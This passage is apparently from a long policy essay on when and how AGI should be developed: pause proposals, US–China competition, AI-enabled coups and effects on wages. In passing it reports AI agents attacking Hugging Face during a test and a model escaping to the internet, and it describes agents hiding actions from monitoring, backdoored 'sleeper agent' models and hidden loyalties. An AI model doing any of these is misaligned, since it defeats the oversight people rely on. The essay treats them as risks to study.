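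People of different ages also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old gains from a year's delay if it reduces the risk by just 0.06 percentage points, while someone with a 5% chance of dying that year needs a reduction of 4.5 points. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want AGI early, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring AGI sooner. For the poor, this assumes that the benefits would reach them.

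### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's fuller models allow for people caring less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life counts for half as much if it comes 23 years later. This favours waiting longer, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. In the launch-or-never model, the discount alone would lower the tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%. If life after AGI were also twice as good as life now, the tolerable risk would rise to 72%, and the best delay would shorten again.

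He also considers people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. These people value extra years less if they already expect many, so they should wait somewhat longer for AGI.

Bostrom's main conclusion depends on when safety research works best. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a system ready to deploy, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very fast for the first few weeks or months of this stage, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

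The length of the pause can depend on test results. In one version of the model, researchers keep testing the system while they improve it, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it fails. This policy requires decision-makers who will act on bad results.

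If a treatment for ageing arrived before AGI, far fewer people would die during a delay, and people who care about the distant future might reasonably wait for decades. But Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around the time of AGI is more likely to be an increase, for example because AI has made biological weapons easier to build.

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, which exposes a weakness in this plan. A pause before deployment protects people only if developers can contain the system they are studying. The danger could also grow while the system is still in-house if it helps to build its successor.

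Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls when AGI arrives and attempts to delay it could have other harmful effects.

### Future generations

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered delay from the impersonal view. He now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity will flourish for a billion years if it survives. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. On the earlier calculation, a delay of just one year benefits people alive today only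 if the reduction is over half a million times larger.

Some delays fail even this test. If other dangers carry a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction that AGI would remove, a ten-year delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset them. A pause that became permanent could also deprive future generations of nearly everything that AGI might have given them. The two papers are compatible because they concern the interests of different people. But anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations should usually accept longer delays than the 2026 paper suggests.

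### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He complains that Bostrom can dismiss criticism by saying he only calculated where one moral view leads, even though Bostrom chose to publish that calculation first and consider future generations later. Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects that they would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

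Bostrom anticipates part of this. He says openly that he considers only existing people, and he acknowledges that what people say they want may differ from their narrow self-interest, because they care about their grandchildren or future generations, or disagree about how dangerous AGI is. To show that old people value more life, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that they want to live, but it may also count against his gamble, because people who won't trade more than a month for good health might refuse to risk all the time they have left.

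None of this addresses the demand for consent. But a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for dying patients who might have preferred to take the risk.

### Why an AI company called for slower progress

The surveys described earlier found that AI researchers disagree about whether to slow down. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. Anthropic said every leading company would have to take part and would need a credible way to show it had complied.

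Its chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were the growing role of AI in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

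Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

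Amodei's disagreement with Bostrom is largely about timing. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once AGI exists, while Amodei thinks a very productive period has already begun. If Amodei is right, Bostrom's reasoning also gives some support to slowing down now.

A little evidence supports Amodei's view. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. So even a short pause can produce useful work. But OpenAI was fixing its security, which is easier than making sure a model has the right goals. METR and Redwood Research had also found a way for agents to hide hundreds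 of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, one of the three leaders, thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American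 dominance.

### From a two-week wait to a permanent ban

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No security incident prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more.

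Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a law that includes a waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that people have time to study each model first. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the same day for "evolving limits" on how far AI surpasses people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules, which they first proposed in September.

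| Who | What they would limit | When work could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, voluntarily | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for models that are much more capable than earlier ones | After about 60–90 days, or longer if the regulator decides |
| Altman and Brockman | Progress beyond successive levels of capability | Once developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |
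| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI, and superintelligence | For advanced AI, once regulators have set safety requirements; for superintelligence, never |

A 90-day wait that delayed AGI by 90 days would need to reduce a 10% risk by only about 0.16 percentage points to benefit people alive today. This is a fairly low bar, provided that competitors wait too. Repeated waits would lengthen the delay, but what researchers learned from each model would also accumulate.

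Critics doubt that Anthropic's voluntary measures do much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check either the original training date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, before its stock market debut, and it released new models ten days before the debut. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. These are strong objections to a voluntary promise, but they are weaker against a law that lets independent evaluators inspect a company's work.

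Others object to the law itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it, and that rules written around the largest companies would shut out newcomers. The second objection is weaker here because Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier.

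In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticizes Anthropic from the other side. He finds its approach to safety woefully inadequate and says that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if every relevant country joined, so thezvi asks whether Amodei would then support a pause and, if not, why he is so confident that Anthropic can make AI safe.

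### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists over a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. Work could move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could push development into secret military programmes, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of surveillance.

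Computing power can accumulate during a pause in training, which could make the next advance more abrupt. Suppose a government stops companies from training larger models for three years, but the computing power available for training keeps doubling every year. When the pause ends, a company could train a model with eight times as much computing power in one step. Without the pause, researchers would have seen two intermediate generations first and could have learned from their failures. Limiting chips as well as training would reduce this jump, but it would be harder to enforce and could slow useful applications of AI.

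These dangers are more serious for a long, general pause than for short waits between models. A 90-day wait leaves little time for computing power to accumulate, and researchers can still study each generation. Its main weakness is that some dangerous behaviour could take longer than 90 days to find, so the regulator's power to extend the wait matters.

The Sanders–Casar bill would protect people better if companies can't make superintelligence safe, but it raises Bostrom's worry about losing the benefits for ever. It also needs a workable definition of the systems it bans. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes them as AI that exceeds the human brain at most functions or could threaten humanity. A regulator would have to decide when a model that is already better than people at many tasks has become better at most of them.

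Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have a majority, but The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill.

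## Does it matter who builds AGI first?

If a country slowed its own AI development, another country might build AGI first. That would matter enormously if a short lead could become lasting power over everyone else, though the leader would have to overcome several obstacles. A small group trying to seize power in its own country would need a much smaller lead. The limits on whoever builds AGI may therefore matter as much as which country builds it.

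### How a lead could turn into dominance

The argument is that whoever has the best AI can use it to speed up AI research and build a better one, while rivals work with slower tools. If the leader is six months ahead and the quality of AI, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month for both, the same six-month lead eventually makes the leader's AI 64 times as good. The leader could use it to design weapons, break into rivals' computers or make its economy grow much faster than theirs.

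Fast imitation would keep the gap between the leader and its rivals small. A rival that could reproduce each advance within a month would never be more than one doubling behind. Advances spread when researchers change employers, companies study one another's products, and some companies publish open-weight models that anyone can download. But imitation gets harder if the leader keeps its best systems for internal use, which it would have good reason to do once those systems were doing its research.

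A rival could close the gap immediately by stealing the leader's model, but it would still need chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the rival could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and would probably fall behind again. An advantage in chips may therefore last longer than an advantage in models. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Computing power limits the leader too, since AI researchers need it for experiments. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that even without that limit, AI research might not keep accelerating by itself.

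Turning better AI into economic power could take much longer. LEAP's median expert put growth in advanced economies at 5% in 2050 under rapid AI progress. If AI raised American growth to that rate while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, the United States would need 57 years to go from roughly a quarter of world output to half. At 10% growth it would need 17 years, and at 30% less than five.

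The American nuclear monopoly is a partial precedent for the military lead that AGI might give a country. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that spies had helped it build. The Americans had few bombs at first and were unwilling to start another war to protect their monopoly. AGI could be different because it might design better AGI and run factories, which a bomb can't do. But nuclear weapons would also limit what a leader in AGI could do. Even a country that could stop 99% of a rival's 200 warheads would still be hit by two.

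If AI research accelerates sharply, whoever builds AGI first seems likely to gain a large temporary advantage. Lasting dominance over other nuclear powers within a year or two seems much less likely, since the leader would need very fast progress, excellent security and a way around nuclear deterrence. Over a decade or two, much faster economic growth could also give the leader lasting dominance.

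### Who could restrain the builder

| Who builds AGI first | Who could restrain it | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company | Regulators, courts, shareholders and its own staff | Executives gain abilities that officials don't understand, or cut corners to beat competitors |
| A democratic government | Voters, legislators, courts, journalists and allies | Secrecy hides the project from most of them, and a leader uses it against opponents |
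| An authoritarian government | Officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, and foreign powers | AGI replaces those officials and soldiers, and the regime becomes permanent |
| An international project | Member governments | Members can't agree, or the strongest one takes over |
| Several builders at once | One another, and their governments | They race, and each adds another chance of an accident or theft |

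A company has no army, so to take over a country it would have to deceive the government, win it over or build weapons in secret. If a government took control of the leading AI company for reasons of national security, the same few people could command both the company and the army. An authoritarian government is the most worrying owner because it starts with the fewest restraints, but a democratic one could lose its restraints after building AGI.

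Whether several builders are safer than one depends on the danger. If each of five builders independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. But if one builder wants to rule everyone else, the other four offer some protection because they have comparable AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a single project. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Its preferred model is Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 through which many countries jointly owned a satellite network. Countries that invested more had more votes, so the United States could join without giving up most of its influence.

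Although that feature makes American support more plausible, it makes the project a weaker restraint on the United States. A monopoly would end the race between builders, but if one member took control, nobody else would have similar technology to resist with. The proposal also requires countries to agree on a treaty before somebody builds AGI, which would be very difficult if the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 or 2028 is right.

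### How a small group could seize power in a democracy

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Coup plotters usually need thousands of people to obey them, any of whom can refuse or warn someone.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders, so he would no longer have to persuade anyone. This is the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that here someone causes it on purpose.

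The head of an AI company could use hidden loyalties instead. He might have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve him when it receives a certain signal. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on without further human involvement. The army might then buy robots that ran on the company's AI, inspect them, find nothing wrong and deploy them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that inspections could miss this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The result shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain behaviour its users don't know about. However, the researchers planted a simple trigger in fairly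 weak models, so the result doesn't show that anyone could hide a plan as complicated as a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's remaining concern is exclusive access. A few insiders might be the only people for several months with AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could use it to gain influence legally at first, and resort to force only when nobody could stop them.

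The report recommends that companies train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, test models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent institutions. It also recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI and buy systems for critical work from more than one supplier. If the army used AI from three companies, for example, someone who had corrupted only one company's systems would not control the other two companies' systems.

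Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. Giving more institutions access to powerful AI makes theft and misuse easier. An AI that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, and people may disagree about that during a constitutional crisis. Training AI to refuse its commanders could also make it harder to correct if its judgement is bad. A narrow rule against obvious crimes, such as firing on a parliament, would avoid much of this problem but do little to stop a leader who gained power gradually.

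Sceptics can also point out that robots can't yet replace an army or a civil service. That makes a sudden coup of this kind unlikely in the next year or two, but governments are moving towards more automation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military, but neither has passed.

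A reader who replied to the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could hardly ask other people to supervise it. This seems right for a hurried, secret coup. People sometimes treat coups and loss of control as competing worries, since AI that obeys a dictator is at least obeying someone, but on this argument the first could lead to the second. A successful coup would still be bad for everyone else, though it would be some evidence that the AI did what its users wanted, as the same reader acknowledges.

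LEAP's panel considered a broader danger that includes elected leaders dismantling democracy step by step. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index currently classes as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster expect about the same number of authoritarian countries among the ten in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

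If the eight countries had equal and independent chances, these figures would imply about a 12% chance for each. Political movements spread across borders, so the real chances are not independent. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states thought that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. As with LEAP's other conditional forecasts, AI may not explain the whole difference. The figures still suggest that a lead for the democracies would not reliably ensure democratic control, because the leading country could become authoritarian after it had won.

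### Should the United States race China?

The strategic case for American leadership is that China's government would face fewer restraints if it built AGI first. Bessent, quoted by Frudd, also says that the best protection against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay at the frontier. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong, since agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

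Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a comfortable American lead would allow time for safety work that a close race would not. A country two years ahead could spend one of them testing its systems and still finish first. But this makes AGI safer only if the leader is willing to use up its lead, and President Trump's remark in November that "whoever wins SI wins" gives little sign of that. (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

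An invented example shows how racing can leave both countries worse off. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, coming second 40, and a catastrophe that destroys both 0. The winner has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe if it was careful and a 20% chance if it rushed. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. The table shows what each choice is worth to a country on average.

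| | If the other country is careful | If the other country rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful | 66.5 | 38.3 |
| Rush | 75.8 | 56.0 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Yet when both rush, each gets 56 instead of the 66.5 it would get if both were careful. An agreement to be careful would help both, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need a way to detect and punish cheating. The example assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If neither country could control a superintelligence, coming first would be worth far less than 100.

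In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would be unlikely to tolerate an American attempt to gain permanent superiority. China could sabotage training with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter both countries from seeking dominance. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more chips at home, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

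Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at the RAND Corporation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before a breakthrough that might happen inside a computer, so a government could strike too early or learn of the breakthrough too late. Countries could also scatter or bury their data centres to make them harder to sabotage. The threat of sabotage may well discourage an open race for superintelligence, but it could also encourage secrecy and lead to a war based on a mistaken estimate of a rival's progress.

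Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in November that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wants AI researchers to leave what he calls the default path.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments opened a new AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. *Urgent* (2026), an account of the visit by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

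In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the US and China could alert each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. American companies took months to notice some of the 2026 break-ins, so mandatory reporting alone would probably be a big improvement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

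Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

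The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on weapons. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or must confirm each strike. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

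*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue.

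An incident channel could prevent a war that starts because one country mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, and it would require little from either country. But none of these agreements limits how quickly the two countries develop AI or lets them inspect each other's work, so they barely change the incentives to race.

### Letting the world buy shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes changing those incentives through ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people around the world could buy shares. The companies would need stronger corporate governance, and investors would need protection against governments seizing their property. Countries could add international agreements where useful and feasible.

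*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that foreign governments, as well as individuals, could invest. It also reports Bostrom's argument that the model is robust because it relies on property rights, which have a long record in practice, instead of newly designed institutions. Bostrom describes today's arrangements as an imperfect and partial version of the model, and says he isn't proposing it out of strong conviction. He thinks it compares well with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon and there is little time to create something new.

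Shared ownership makes losing less harmful. In the race above, suppose foreign shareholdings moved 15 of the winner's 100 points to the loser. A country that expected its rival to be careful would then do slightly better by being careful too than by rushing. It would still rush if it expected the rival to rush, so the countries would need ways to check on each other. If investors saw a 50% chance that the winning government would seize their shares, the shareholdings would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

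The proposal's main weakness is the risk of seizure. Property rights have protected investors in ordinary companies, but a government might behave differently towards a company whose product could decide a war. People also need savings to buy shares, so most of humanity would own very little unless governments taxed the profits or bought shares for their citizens. Owning shares also wouldn't necessarily give foreigners a say in how the company used AGI. A government that is tightening controls on the chips China can rent seems unlikely to welcome Chinese investors into its leading AI companies, though it might accept investors from allied countries first.

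## Who would receive the economic gains?

If machines replaced most labour, income could well move from workers to owners of capital, and people who live on wages could become poorer even as the world became much richer. Bostrom's plan to let the world buy shares in AGI companies would matter most if income shifted this way. Economists expect wealth in the United States to be more concentrated by 2050, but the typical household to be better off. Faster AI progress would probably help poor countries too, but they might catch up with rich ones more slowly.

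### How output can double while wages fall

Capital means machines, buildings and other productive assets. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses hammers and hands to explain why workers have usually gained from capital. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. A robot that can swing a hammer changes this, because its owner no longer has to hire anyone to do it.

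How the gains are divided depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between capital and labour. Say workers get 60% of all income, owners get 40%, and the amount of capital per worker quadruples. In a standard model, the ratio of the owners' share to the workers' share is multiplied by

4^((σ − 1)/σ).

Labour's share rises to 86% if σ is 0.5 and falls to 43% if σ is 2. Even in the second case, the extra capital raises wages, though by less than it raises output. Wages usually fall only if machines take over work that people used to do and not enough new work appears.

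For example, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AGI doubles output to 200, but labour's share falls from 60% to 25%. Workers now get 50, about 17% less than before, and owners get 150. Total wages would have risen only if labour's share had stayed above 30%.

A household that lives entirely on average wages loses 17% of its income, but one that initially gets more than about 6% of its income from capital ends up with more, as long as its assets do as well as everyone else's. Capital owners gain 11 times what workers lose, so transferring less than 7% of the owners' new total income would fully compensate workers. Transferring 47% would double workers' income, matching the doubling of output.

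### Will human work stay scarce?

Economists disagree about whether new work would appear fast enough to replace the work AGI takes over. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction between a displacement effect, when machines take over people's tasks, and a reinstatement effect, when new tasks create demand for labour. Reinstatement has been strong in the past. Most people once worked on farms, and their descendants found jobs that hadn't existed before. AGI could be different because it might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do.

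Some work might stay valuable because people want a person to do it, as with a live concert or a priest's visit. People may also have to check what AI produces, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats their time for this as scarce. But if only a few experts can check AI's work, the high pay for checking won't help most workers.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If computing power that can do an accountant's job costs $30,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay an accountant more. Labour's share of GDP approaches zero as output keeps growing, but wages don't have to fall to zero. If total wages stayed at 60 while output grew from 100 to 6,000, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1%. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that much of today's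 work may never be automated, because computing power would go to tasks that matter more for growth. In that case, many people would keep their jobs but get little of the growth.

Trammell and Patel also expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. Past trends give these claims limited support. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies raising prices further above their costs, rather than from productive machines.

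Inequality could also grow among workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model in which wages rise faster than GDP for people who build AI and fall for people whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers. The wages of workers in neither group, such as nurses, rise in line with GDP. The model's results are more hopeful than those of Restrepo's model, mainly because it assumes that AI never learns to do work like nursing.

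### What economists forecast for the United States

The survey by Karger and colleagues, whose growth forecasts appeared earlier, also asked about wealth and work. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Recent level | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
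| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. With rapid progress, the economy would more than double between 2025 and 2050, while the median household's income would be only 24% above its 2023 level. Even so, the economists expect workers to fare better than in the invented example. Their forecasts for output and labour's share together imply that total labour income would be about 13% higher with rapid progress than in their all-things-considered forecast.

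Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists were very unsure about participation in 2050, with a typical 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. AI experts were more pessimistic about workers, expecting a labour share of 40% and a median income of $95,000. Superforecasters expected the richest tenth to hold only 75% of wealth even with rapid progress.

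### What has happened to workers so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month and found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

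Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Firms mostly cut hiring of young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline was largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, possibly because much of what they know comes from practice and isn't written down.

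Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. Karger and colleagues also mention a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found similar declines among young workers, but no link between those declines and employers' adoption of generative AI.

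Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they counted people outside the labour force who wanted a job. It is compatible with fewer graduates finding programming jobs, because a graduate who works in a café instead is still employed.

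A weak job market explains part of young people's trouble finding work. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports on research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis into unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025. The researchers attributed a rise of 2.9 percentage points to a shortage of job openings and 1.1 points to employers' growing demand for AI-related skills. But Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports that the researchers measured the skills job advertisements asked for, not whether firms used AI to do the work. If AI led a company to stop advertising junior posts, this method could count the effect as a shortage of openings.

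South Korea shows a similar pattern by age. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that the country had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 94% of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in those industries. Losses in both countries were larger where AI automates work, so AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody has yet reliably measured by how much.

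### Would poor countries catch up?

LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to raise growth more in rich countries than in poorer ones. They forecast 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050, more than double the recent rate of about 2%. For emerging and developing economies, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025.

Poor countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but by a smaller margin. Suppose a country produces a quarter as much per person as a rich one, and neither population changes. If the poorer country grew by 4.4% a year and the richer one by 2%, the poorer country would catch up in about 60 years. If they grew by 6% and 5%, catching up would take nearly 150 years. People in the poorer country would still be better off with 6% growth, because after 25 years they would be about 46% richer than with 4.4% growth.

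Some forecasters thought AI would stop poor countries from escaping poverty in the usual way. Countries such as South Korea grew rich partly by moving farm workers into factories that could sell cheaply abroad because wages were low. If robots in Germany or the United States could make the same goods for less, companies would have little reason to build factories in poorer countries. Call centres and office services in India and the Philippines could similarly lose work to AI.

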